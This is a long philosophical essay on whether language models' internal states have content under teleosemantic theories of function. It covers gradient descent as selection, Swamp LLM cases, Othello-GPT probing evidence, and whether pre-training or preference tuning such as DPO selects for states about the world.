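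Selection doesn't seem to require random variation. If a species' mutations tended to be helpful, its eyes would still be for seeing, because it would still have kept them for letting its ancestors see. The rat in the cage doesn't behave at random, since a hungry rat is more likely to poke at things than to sit still.

Their appeal to goals is less convincing. A marble in a bowl moves in whatever direction takes it lower, and it ends up at the bottom unless something blocks it. We could call the bottom its goal and the obstacle an abnormal condition, but the marble doesn't have the function of being there. The trained model, unlike the marble, has parts that remain in place because of what they did. A better reply to the worry about randomness would appeal to this difference.

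The same problem affects an informal version of teleosemantics discussed by people interested in AI safety, on which a symbol is about whatever someone or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. It offers an attractive explanation of why a map is about a city and not the reverse. Each carries information about the other, but people adjusted the map to fit the city. This version also covers gradient descent without any argument about mutations. However, it needs an account of which processes count as optimisation, and the obvious way to exclude the marble is to require that things persist because of their effects.

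A more troublesome difference is that the competitors in gradient descent are mostly hypothetical. The gradient measures how the loss would change if a weight were slightly larger, but no model with the larger weight exists for comparison. When training begins, no state in the model has anything to do with flies. Training makes the first small change towards a state that does because of what that change would do, whereas a selected-effects function depends on what something has already done.

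This is a real difference, but I don't think it prevents states from acquiring functions.

Natural selection, too, explains a mutation's spread and survival by its effects, but not its first appearance. Once a weak version of the state exists, it affects the model's predictions, and the program's later changes depend on how active the state was during those predictions. From then on, the state's past effects explain why it is still there.

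Developers can also train small networks by making random changes to the parameters and keeping those that lower the loss. Teleosemanticists can say that this method and gradient descent share the history that matters for function, since in both, states persisted because they lowered the loss. They can't argue that the weights would have the same functions just because both methods arrived at the same weights, since they hold that identical things with different histories can differ in function.

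Justin Garson's account of functions, which doesn't require copying, was partly a response to cases like the competition among synapses in a developing brain. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a pebble's function, so Garson requires the surviving items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. A lone model doesn't belong to such a population, but the states inside it arguably do, because states that do the same job compete for reinforcement. Once other states have raised the probability of "fly" from 0.5 to 0.95, the factor 1 − *p* in the calculation above falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and a new state that also favours "fly" gets only a tenth of the reinforcement it would have received before.

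Nicholas Shea's account covers language model training more easily because it already allows for learning with feedback, and a trained model predicts tokens well across a wide enough range of contexts to meet his robustness requirement. Neither account implies that the model's functions concern things in the world, such as frogs and flies. That depends on what pre-training selects for. People also choose the loss, which raises the further question of whether the functions are borrowed from the designers.

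### Which part of the model has the function?

Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to arrangements of weights but content to activations, the temporary patterns of activity in a model as it processes a particular text. This looks like a mismatch. An activation is gone once the model finishes its calculation, so training can't preserve it. Weights last, but a weight is the same whether the model is processing a sentence about frogs or one about taxes, so it is a poor candidate for representing that a frog is present.

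A frog inherits the circuit that detects its prey, and each firing of that circuit lasts only a moment. Selection preserved the circuit because it produced the right firings at the right times, and this history gives the firings their functions. Millikan's idea that new states can inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them lets us treat language models the same way. The weights are the mechanism that training preserved, and the activations are the states that the weights are supposed to produce.

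A single weight is usually too small a unit. The gradient gives it its own adjustment, but what it does depends on many other weights, and it may contribute to thousands of unrelated predictions. The whole model is too large a unit. It may have the function of predicting text, but that doesn't tell us what a state inside it represents, just as knowing how a frog lives doesn't tell us what one of its nerve cells detects. Coelho Mollo and Millière choose a unit between these two. When they discuss a model trained on the board game Othello, they assign functions to directions in its activation space. A direction is a pattern across many numbers, and the model's activity can lie further or less far along it.

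Such a space has infinitely many directions, and most do nothing of interest. Researchers often look for the interesting ones with a probe, a separate program that learns to read some feature of the input from the model's activations. But a probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. A direction that makes no difference to the output can't have lowered the loss, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so.

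Researchers can check for this by changing the activations by hand. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of the prompt "I ate these", after which a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more probable, the model was using that representation. This is good evidence about what the state does now, but its function depends on what it did during training. The state might have survived because it shared weights with a useful one, as the heart's noise came along with its pumping. To rule that out, researchers would have to repeat the edits on saved versions of the model from different stages of training.

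Fintan Mallory asks on The Brains Blog what the vehicles of representation in a trained network are. The question becomes harder for systems that combine a language model with memory, search tools and programs that carry out its plans. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the original model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system or a process spread out over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. That seems sensible, because a search tool added later has not been through the model's training.

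### Swampman and two unlikely models

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica greets his friends in English and goes home to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But Davidson held that the replica couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean what he did by "house", because it had never learned the word.

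Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two similar cases for language models. In Swamp LLM, a developer trains a model, *M*₁, with the usual pre-training and preference tuning. Another model, *M*₂, has had no training, but its random starting parameters happen to match *M*₁'s trained parameters exactly. The two models assign the same probabilities to responses to any prompt. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if *M*₁ has states about the world, *M*₂ doesn't.

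One of their reasons is that *M*₂ has no causal-informational relations to the world, at least at the moment it begins to exist. This reason stops applying as soon as someone types a question about frogs, because the model's states then respond to words that a person wrote after learning about frogs. Their other reason is that *M*₂ has no functions, because no process of selection or learning produced it. Nothing therefore makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. This reason still applies after the first prompt, but they add that even a short period of further training would begin to give *M*₂ the functions it lacks.

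In Lucky Pre-Training, *M*₂ has gone through pre-training but not preference tuning, and it again ends up with the same parameters as the fully trained *M*₁. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that *M*₂'s states have whatever content pre-training can provide, but lack any content that the corresponding states in *M*₁ owe to preference tuning.

Neither case will ever happen. When two ordinary models have identical parameters, it is because someone copied a file. The copy has those parameters because they worked in the original, so it inherits the original's functions, as a chick's wings inherit the functions of its parents' wings. The historical view therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot loses its content when a company moves it to a new computer.

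The idea that two models with the same parameters could differ in what they represent is less strange than it may seem, because we already accept such differences elsewhere. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a photograph of an identical twin. It is a photograph of her and not her sister, although it resembles both equally well, because the light that made the picture came from her. Although a photograph gets its subject from a single event and a trained state gets its function from a long process, we can't determine either by examining the finished object alone.

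A stronger objection is that content is supposed to help explain behaviour. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ behave identically, a difference in content explains no difference in what they do. Teleosemanticists can reply that content explains why a system's states suit its task. *M*₁ answers questions about frogs well because training kept the states that helped it do so, whereas *M*₂ answers them well by chance. But this reply accepts that a model's history doesn't help us predict what it will do next once we know its parameters and the prompt. Researchers who examine and edit the activations of both models will also get identical results, so they can't establish that a state has content without knowing something about how the model came to be.

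A more realistic case makes the drawback clearer. Suppose a developer tests two pre-trained models for accuracy and deletes the worse one. The remaining model's parameters haven't changed, but it has survived partly because some of its states made it accurate. On a sufficiently broad account of selection, those states may have gained a function when the other model was deleted. This sounds odd, but it also happens in biology. If birds arrive on an island where the beetles are already green, the colour can acquire the function of hiding the beetles without changing.

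Papineau's reply to swampman is that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation actually is, much as chemistry tells us what water is, so our intuitions about creatures that don't exist are weak evidence against it. This reply is easier to accept for models than for people. Much of the resistance to Davidson's verdict comes from the feeling that the replica would be hungry and remember its childhood. We can ask whether *M*₂'s states represent frogs without supposing anything like that about it. The verdict on Swamp LLM is therefore acceptable to someone who already thinks that functions depend on history.

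Lucky Pre-Training is harder to judge. Suppose both models output "The capital of Australia is Sydney." If preference tuning gave the relevant state in *M*₁ the function of tracking capitals, that state misrepresents Australia. The same state in *M*₂ misrepresents Australia only if predicting text was enough to give it that function.

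## Can predicting the next word select for states about the world?

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière doubted that predicting text could give a model's states functions that concern the world. A prediction succeeds if it matches the next token, and they took that standard to lie wholly within language. But in their 2026 summary, they argue that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, though they are more tentative about this than about later training. If they are right, even a model that has had only pre-training can be wrong about Australia when it outputs "Sydney".

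### The argument from pre-training

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Text bears the world's imprint, because people write about things they have seen, used or heard about.
2. People describe the same state of affairs in many different wordings.
3. It is cheaper for a model to track the state of affairs than to memorise all the wordings.
4. Training therefore favours internal states that track states of affairs.
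5. A state that persisted because it tracked something has the function of tracking it.
6. So pre-training can give a model states with the function of tracking things in the world.

The first premise supplies the causal-informational relation. If Poland moved its capital, people would eventually write different sentences about Poland. Even the order of words can carry information. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

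Williams sees a difficulty here, because we often talk about things that are absent, past, imaginary or merely possible, which makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That is true, but the premise doesn't require words to indicate what is near the speaker. What people write about coconuts also depends on general facts about them, such as that they grow on palms and have hard shells. The premise is therefore safer for lasting facts that many people write about than for whether a coconut was on a particular table last Tuesday.

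The second premise is plainly true. A small example illustrates the third. Suppose a community talks about only 10 situations, such as the river being in flood or the bridge being closed, and has 1,000 ways of wording each. A model that stores every sentence separately needs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 items. A model that stores the situations separately from the ways of wording them needs only 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. An eleventh situation would add 1,000 items to the first model and one to the second.

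The saving grows quickly when situations have parts. Suppose a situation has five parts, each of which can be in any of four conditions. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but only 5 × 4 = 20 conditions to keep track of. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes this comparison for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. The space a network needs grows exponentially with the number of parts if it represents all the combinations together, but only linearly if it represents the parts separately.

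These figures are based on the assumption that any wording can go with any situation. In real text, people announce a death differently from a football score, so a model that kept situation and wording entirely separate would make some bad predictions. It would need extra items to handle the exceptions, but it would take almost 9,000 extra items to cancel out the reduction.

### Prediction and compression

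People often support the third premise by saying that prediction is a form of compression. Suppose Anna wants to send a document to a friend, and both have copies of the same language model. She doesn't have to spell out every token, because the model gives some tokens much higher probabilities than others. If the model gives a token probability *p*, sending it takes about −log₂ *p* bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Apart from the choice of unit, this number of bits is the loss that pre-training reduces, so a model with half the average loss lets Anna send the document in half as many bits.

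This is correct, but it doesn't show that training favours the economical model in the example. Anna's friend already has the model, so its size doesn't count towards the length of her message. If he didn't have it, she would have to send it too, and then it would matter whether it contained 10,000 items or 1,010. The saving in premise 3 is in the size of the model, but the loss measures only the length of the message. A model that memorised the 10,000 sentences could therefore have the same loss on them as one that separated situations from wordings.

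### From cheaper to selected

We therefore need to explain why training would preserve compact solutions. One possible reason is that a model has a limited number of parameters and can't memorise everything. This must be part of the explanation, but large models can store a lot and do memorise some passages word for word. Another possible reason is weight decay, which probably helped the general method replace the memorised sums in Nanda's small arithmetic model. But weight decay penalises large weights, which isn't quite the same as penalising a large number of stored items.

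A better reason is that most sentences in pre-training are new to the model. Storing a sentence lowers the loss only if that sentence, or a large part of it, appears again, whereas a state that tracks whether the river is in flood can help the model predict wording it has never processed.

A state for the flood should also develop faster than an item that stores one wording. Suppose each of the 10,000 sentences appears once in the training text. The state is active in 1,000 of them, so it has 1,000 chances to lower the loss and be strengthened, compared with one chance for the item. Once the state has developed, it would leave little reinforcement for the stored sentences.

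These last two reasons concern what the state did during training, and a selected-effects function depends on that history. Economy alone doesn't establish such a function, since a network might be economical only because networks of its kind easily form such arrangements.

There is some evidence that this happens. *Transformers learn factored representations* derives what a network's activity should look like if it represents the parts of a process jointly or separately, and compares both with the activity of transformers trained to predict the next token. The transformers represented the parts in separate, perpendicular subspaces of their activation space, even when this made their predictions worse. Separating the parts can worsen predictions when the parts depend on one another, because the separate representation leaves out some of that dependence.

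Training to reduce the loss can't have favoured an arrangement because it raised the loss. At least in those cases, the tendency to track parts separately must come from the network's design or the way gradient descent works. But a network that tracks each part separately still predicts much better than one that doesn't track them at all, even if it predicts a little worse than one that tracks them jointly. Selection could therefore explain why the network has a state for the flood, even if it doesn't explain why that state is separate from the state for the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would be stronger if its third premise focused less on efficiency and more on the model's success with wordings absent from its training data.

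### A network that learned a board it never saw

The best-known evidence that text prediction can favour such states comes from Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. To make a legal move, a player must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board.

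In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start with discs on them. They used about 140,000 games played by people and, separately, millions of games in which a computer picked legal moves at random. They trained the network only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They wanted to know whether a network like this memorises superficial patterns in the sequences or represents the process that produces them.

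They looked for the board with 64 probes, one for each square. Each probe classified its square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The probes were wrong 26.2% of the time with an untrained network and 1.7% with a trained one. The comparison is needed because a probe can learn to infer part of the board itself. Even an untrained network's activations carry some information about which moves have occurred, and the probes can guess a fair number of squares from that.

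Li and colleagues then tested whether the network was using this information. Partway through a game, they changed its activations until the probe for a chosen square gave a different colour, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a legal game, so the network can't have memorised them.

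The probes were small neural networks, so they might have constructed the board themselves rather than found it in Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues had found that simpler, linear probes did much worse. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that a linear probe works well if it looks for a different property. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because the network predicts both players' moves and the same rules apply to each, so it doesn't need the colours themselves. It is also a mild example of a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously, that a model's contents may not match the concepts people would use for the same task.

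The result has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to the newer Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They report that all the models learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that doesn't rely on labelled examples.

Othello-GPT is a good case for teleosemantics because we can see why tracking the board would have reduced the network's training loss. Giving probability to illegal moves increases the loss, and which moves are illegal depends on the board. The interventions show that the states which track the board affect the network's predictions in the right way. Li and colleagues intervened on a finished network, but the states probably had similar effects while training was strengthening them.

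### Underlying structure or shortcuts?

A network can predict well without representing everything that we would use to explain its data. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century without knowing about the gravitational force that Isaac Newton later used to explain them. Newton's theory also applies to tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's account of orbits does not cover.

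Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained on orbits had learned only to predict them, as Kepler could, or had also learned the laws of force that explain them, as Newton did. The model predicted the paths of planets accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet at each point. A small set is compatible with many general rules, so the model's answers in new cases depend on the tendencies it already has. If it had been using something like Newton's theory, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right, but it got them wrong. They also used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's answers, and it produced a nonsensical law of force.

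This counts heavily against the view that accurate prediction must lead a model to the deepest explanation of its data, but less against Coelho Mollo and Millière. Selection favours states that improve the predictions a system must make, and Kepler's example suggests that a system can predict orbits without a state for force. Similarly, a frog has no state for the chemistry of flies, although that chemistry explains why eating them is good for it. The model might still have had states for a planet's position and motion, and those states would be about planets if the positions in its training data came from real ones.

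Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello are harder to reconcile with selection for states about the world. They found that the models were inclined to rely on the set of legal next moves. Two Othello boards can differ in several discs and yet allow exactly the same moves, and a model with this inclination will tend to treat such boards alike when it learns a new task. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results, since a model may contain information about individual discs even if it mainly relies on the coarser summary of legal moves. But that summary is a list of tokens that may come next, so if training favoured it, it looks like a state about the text.

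There is also evidence that transformers keep more information than they need to predict the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) describes networks trained on sequences from a simple process with hidden states. An observer who knew the process could work out the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far, updating these probabilities after each token. The researchers found the same pattern of probabilities in the networks' activations. They argue that a network has to distinguish situations that lead to different futures, even when those situations make the same next token likely.

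Training on next-token prediction can preserve a state that doesn't help predict the next token, because the state may help predict a later one. When a transformer predicts the tenth token, it uses activations it computed at earlier positions, so an error at the tenth token can change how it learns to process the third. This suggests that how much of the board a network tracks depends on whether the extra detail improves later predictions, and on whether the network could just as easily recompute that detail from the list of moves.

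All these networks are small by current standards and were trained on artificial data. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on their tests of inclination did better at learning new tasks that relied on the same underlying structure. So it is at least possible for developers to tell which models have learned the structure, and training that rewarded success on a wide enough range of tasks would presumably favour those models.

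### From Othello to ordinary text

Othello is unusual in ways that help the argument. The moves so far determine the board completely, so each disc always has one correct colour. The rules are few and never change. A list of moves also can't be wrong about the game the way a newspaper can be wrong about a flood, because the game consists of those moves.

This last point limits what Othello-GPT can show. The computer-generated games had no players and no wooden board. If the network has a state about a disc on a square, that disc is part of an abstract position that anyone could work out from the moves and the rules. So Othello-GPT is evidence that selection on sequences can favour states that track something which never appears in the sequences, but not that such states can track something the sequences might be wrong about, which includes most of what people mean by "the world".

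Ordinary text leaves much more about the world undetermined. "The bridge is closed" may be true, out of date, a lie or the first line of a novel, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. There are also far more bridges, closures and novels than a model could have separate states for. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar restriction, since they think the argument is most plausible for formally constrained domains.

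Some parts of ordinary text are more like Othello than others. What a short computer program prints depends on the values of its variables, so a model that kept track of those values would predict the output better. Geography determines text less strictly, but it is stable and many texts agree about it. The distance from Paris to London affects what appears in timetables, holiday stories, weather reports and histories of wars. A state that tracked where Paris is could help predict all of these, whereas a state that tracked whether one small bridge was closed on one afternoon would rarely help. If the argument from pre-training works outside games, it should work best for facts that help predict many texts.

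Researchers have found suggestive patterns in models trained on ordinary text. Williams reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the activity of some language models varies along certain directions with the latitude and longitude of places in a prompt, and along another with the dates of events. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activity that colour words produced in three models with a standard map of how colours look to people. The match was modest but statistically significant, with words for similar colours tending to produce similar activity.

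### When a match with the world counts

One could object that such a match might play no role in what the system does, like the match between a rat's map and a distant sewer. Williams adapts from Shea two conditions that a match must meet to count.

The first is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to respond to the relations that make up the match. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and we could pair them with objects in a room so that their shades matched the objects' sizes. But nothing in the brain responds to the colours of neurons, so the colours don't represent sizes.

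Williams finds some evidence that language models meet this condition in work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, one layer added a vector to the model's activations that changed the output from "Poland", which the model had been set to give, to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and it tended to change China to Beijing and Somalia to Mogadishu. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often made the right city more probable without making it the answer. Still, the relation between a country's position in the activation space and its capital's position seems to affect what the model outputs.

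The second condition, success relevance, is that the system does better at its task the more closely its states match the thing in question. To apply it, we have to know what the task is, which Williams shows is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model trained before the change continues to answer "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

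Williams identifies a model's task from its history, as whatever outcome stabilised the model's dispositions. Pre-training stabilised a disposition to produce probable continuations, whether or not they are true. So a text-bound model that has only been pre-trained has the task of predicting text, and its answer about Poland counts as a success.

Williams leaves open the possibility that something inside such a model is about Poland, because parts of a system can have a different kind of task from the whole. An umbrella shop's task is to sell umbrellas, but the assistant who orders the stock may have the job of keeping track of rain. Likewise, a model might predict text by first representing which cities are in fact capitals. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model could start from the true capital and then change its answer to a wrong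 one.

A model might also predict well without any such step by relying on which city names tend to occur near which country names. This is the most serious rival account of what the model's states represent, and good performance alone doesn't rule it out.

Williams proposes an experiment that might show whether a model is exploiting a match between its activations and the facts or a match between its activations and the patterns of words. The facts and the word patterns differ in places, because people probably mention Australia with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with their capitals. Researchers could adjust the geometry of the model's activations to match the facts more closely, and separately to match the word patterns more closely, then see which change improved the model's performance more. For a model that has only had pre-training, better performance would mean giving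 higher probabilities to the tokens that come next, not giving truer answers.

Yida Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two pre-trained models. They trained probes to find the coordinates of cities in the models' activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at saying which country a city was in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams welcomes the experiment but notes that it scored the answers by whether they were true, whereas the models were pre-trained to predict the next word. It also didn't compare how well the activations matched real locations with how well they matched patterns of words.

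Even the full experiment's result would depend on the minority of countries, such as Australia, where the facts and the patterns of words differ. Like the interventions on Othello-GPT, the experiment would also test only a finished model. But a clear result in favour of the real locations would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument much more directly than another successful probe, because it would connect a state's fit with the world to success at predicting the next word, the only kind of success that counts in pre-training.

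### Learning within a prompt

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière proposed another way for a model without preference tuning to acquire functions that concern the world. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, the prompt paired some colour words with the codes that computers use for colours, such as "red" with (255, 0, 0). The model then had to give the codes for colour words that weren't in the examples, and GPT-3 did this well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that the task goes beyond predicting words, because whether a code is right depends on what the colour is like. While the model is working from the prompt, its states could have the function of tracking colours, and they would misrepresent a colour if the model gave the wrong code.

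Selection is hard to find here because the model's parameters don't change while it processes a prompt, and nobody tells it whether its answer was right. Coelho Mollo and Millière relied on research suggesting that in-context learning is equivalent to a kind of virtual gradient descent, in which the model's activations have the same effect as changes to its weights would have. But some of that research concerned simplified networks and simple tasks, and, as with Swamp LLM, equivalent results don't establish a shared history.

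Even if something like selection happens within the prompt, it favours agreement with the examples. If someone writes a prompt that pairs "red" with the code for blue and shifts all the other colours in the same way, a capable model may well continue the pattern. It will then have adapted successfully to the prompt while giving the wrong code for every colour. When a prompt contains only an instruction, the model's states have no examples to agree or disagree with before it answers.

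Many of these cases have a simpler explanation. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, a post about how transformers handle data from mixed sources, gives the example of two biased coins. Suppose one lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, and somebody picks one at random and keeps tossing it. At first the chance of heads is 50%. After three heads in a row, the probability that it is the 80% coin is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%, so the chance of a fourth head is about 79%. A model trained on many such sequences can learn to make this adjustment. It then applies a method it already had before the first toss, so no state has to survive at the expense of another, even though the process can look like learning by trial and error.

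The state that tracks which coin it is could still have a function. On Millikan's view, a new state can inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it, as an octopus's camouflage does. If pre-training preserved a mechanism because it identified the source of each sequence, then the state it produces for a new sequence has the function of identifying that sequence's source. The same might be true of the colours in Patel and Pavlick's prompt. This seems to be the most promising defence of the argument, but it makes the function depend on what pre-training selected for, so in-context learning is no longer a separate way to get content about the world.

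## Can human ratings of text select for states about the world?

### What a system is for

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a system can represent things it encounters only through text, provided its job concerns those things. He compared GPT-3 with a medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Both take in and produce text, but GPT-3's job was to continue a text in a probable way, which seems to require only information about words. The chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with the user, so it would probably have to keep a record of the user's condition, for example that he has a red patch on his calf and lives in the tropics, and an error in that record would probably lead to a wrong diagnosis.

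Butlin starts with what the whole system is supposed to achieve, works out what information it would need, and concludes that its internal states probably represent that information. He admits that such inferences are uncertain. Williams's example of an umbrella shop whose assistant keeps track of rain shows one way they can fail.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly on a trivia test. Butlin thought that the frequency of sentences explained this better than states about kings and rivers would. GPT-3 may name Richard I as the king before John because many texts do, and we should expect it to repeat popular mistakes for the same reason. On Butlin's view, a purpose bears on a system's content only if it guided how someone made or modified the system. People use dictionaries as doorstops, for example, but that use didn't guide the publisher's choice of words. Similarly, the fact that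 someone could use GPT-3 to diagnose a rash doesn't show that it has states about rashes.

Developers modify language models after pre-training, so this view allows that tuned models may have states about the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Butlin has since changed his position. The distinction is still useful because it draws attention to what a model's training rewards, rather than what the model takes in.

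### Keeping what helps a model give true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a model's proximate function. A model may also have an ultimate function, such as describing something accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. They argue that preference tuning is the clearest source of ultimate functions that concern the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a model that already follows instructions reasonably well. Judges compare pairs of its answers and consider only which one contains more truth and less falsehood. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the two answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney". A judge who knows the answer marks "Canberra", and tuning strengthens the states that made that answer more probable. Over many comparisons, the states that last are those that help the model give true answers. They argue that these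 states last because they carry information the model needs to give such answers, and that the states therefore have the function of carrying it.

The information still comes from text that people wrote about the world, but tuning on human ratings adds a standard of success that the text alone didn't supply. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a rater who rewards accuracy would mark "Sydney" down no matter how many documents called it the capital. That gives us a reason to call the answer a mistake even when it is a good prediction of what people write.

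This argument works even if the model often makes things up. Its states can still be about capitals if tuning kept them because they tracked capitals, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs even though most never do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that helpfulness and harmlessness depend on the world. Advice about a wine stain helps only if it gets the stain out. But the judge probably has no stain to test it on, so she gives high ratings to advice that sounds as if it would work. Factual accuracy is a better case because a judge sometimes knows the answer or can look it up.

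The argument also depends on what the judges are doing when they prefer an answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the judges may be extending the designers' own judgments about what the model should output, providing independent evidence about some fact, or exercising an authority of their own. If a judge prefers a friendlier answer, there may be no further fact for her to be right about. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires verdicts that are evidence, like the verdict on Canberra. In practice, a judge may choose an answer both because it is friendlier and because it is true, and the training data will record only her choice.

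### One pair of answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that adjusts the language model directly from the judges' choices, without a second model to predict their preferences. We can therefore see in one formula what the judges contribute:

*L* = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*a*/*a*₀) − ln(*b*/*b*₀)])

Here *a* is the probability the model now gives to the answer the judge preferred, and *b* is the probability of the other answer. Before tuning, these probabilities were *a*₀ and *b*₀. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger scaling constant *β* keeps the tuned model closer to the original.

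Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" each start with a probability of 0.3, the judge marks "Canberra", and *β* is 1. Before any change, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 1/2, the loss is −ln(1/2), or 0.693.

Now suppose tuning raises "Canberra" to 0.4 and lowers "Sydney" to 0.2. The part in square brackets becomes ln(0.4/0.3) − ln(0.2/0.3), which is ln 2. Since σ(ln 2) is 2/3, the loss falls to −ln(2/3), or 0.405.

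If the judge had wrongly marked "Sydney" as the better answer, the same shift in probabilities would have raised the loss from 0.693 to 1.099, so the program would have shifted them the other way. The formula contains nothing about Australia, so facts about Australia can affect the result only through the judge's label.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows where the formula comes from. Imagine that every answer has a reward *r*. The best tuned model, for a given *β*, multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. We can turn this round to recover the reward from the probabilities:

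*r* = *β* × ln(new probability/old probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

When we subtract the second answer's reward from the first's, the shared term cancels, leaving the expression inside σ. The method assumes that σ of this difference is the chance that a judge prefers the first answer. After the shift in our example, the model's probabilities imply a 2/3 chance that a judge prefers "Canberra". The "reward" is therefore a score fitted to the judges' choices, and an answer's truth raises it only to the extent that truth affects those choices.

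Grindrod's main argument about pre-training could seem to support the view that tuning can't select for anything outside language. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would probably become good at predicting that language and producing new text in the same style, so success at prediction doesn't seem to require functions that concern the world. If we add a judge who picks between strings of this language on a whim, the tuning formula would work exactly as before.

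But an equation for the spread of a gene among frogs contains no term for flies either. Flies matter because some frogs left more offspring by catching them. Similarly, Australia matters to tuning if the judges would have chosen a different answer had the capital been different. The judge with the meaningless strings shows only that we can't tell from the formula alone whether the states that tuning preserves are about the world, and that we also have to know why the judges chose as they did.

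### Is tuning too marginal to matter?

Grindrod accepts that judges' feedback might introduce a function that concerns the world, but he finds it odd that whether language models have meaningful states should depend on "a relatively marginal procedure" that developers had been using for years. He points out that we only ask whether the models have such states because they perform so well, and that they owe this performance mainly to pre-training. GPT-3 was already impressive before anyone tuned it, and on a range of language tasks it beat earlier models that had been fine-tuned. Grindrod doesn't claim that a system must perform well to have content.

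Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability and content are separate, since simple organisms have states with content and an impressive system might have none. A procedure that adds little to a model's abilities can still change what counts as success for its states. In their 2026 summary, they also observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what language models can do, so Grindrod's description fits current models less well than it fitted GPT-3.

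Their main reply seems right. The reason we ask a question needn't be part of its answer. A cough may send someone to the doctor, but it isn't what makes the illness pneumonia. Teleosemanticists should also expect that small events will sometimes give a state or trait a function. Pre-training could build a state that carries information about capitals, and a short period of tuning could then give it the function of carrying that information, much as the green beetles' colour can gain a function when birds arrive.

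However, tuning can be marginal in another way that matters more to a teleosemanticist, because it may test only a few of a model's states. Suppose a tuning set contains 50,000 pairs of answers, of which 100 are about capitals and none is about the capital of Tuvalu. If the model's state for that capital played no part in any comparison, its effects on the comparisons can't explain why it survived tuning.

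On Millikan's view, new states inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. So if a model uses one mechanism to find the capital of any country, and tuning strengthened that mechanism because it led to true answers about Australia and Poland, then the state it produces for Tuvalu can have the function of tracking Tuvalu's capital. The vector that Merullo and his colleagues moved from Poland to other countries suggests that some models have such shared mechanisms. But the transfer didn't always work, so we can't assume that one mechanism handles every country, let alone every subject.

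Judges who reward accuracy might also strengthen a state that makes the model write like a careful reference book. Such writing is usually more accurate, so the answers could improve without selection for any state about capitals. "Canberra" and "Sydney" make a good pair because they differ only in which city they name as the capital. If one answer is also longer, better organised and more confident, we can infer less from the judge's choice about what tuning selected for.

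Grindrod's objection therefore doesn't show that tuning can't give states content, but it is a reason to look at which comparisons the judges made rather than assume that a tuned model has passed a general test of accuracy.

### What do judges actually reward?

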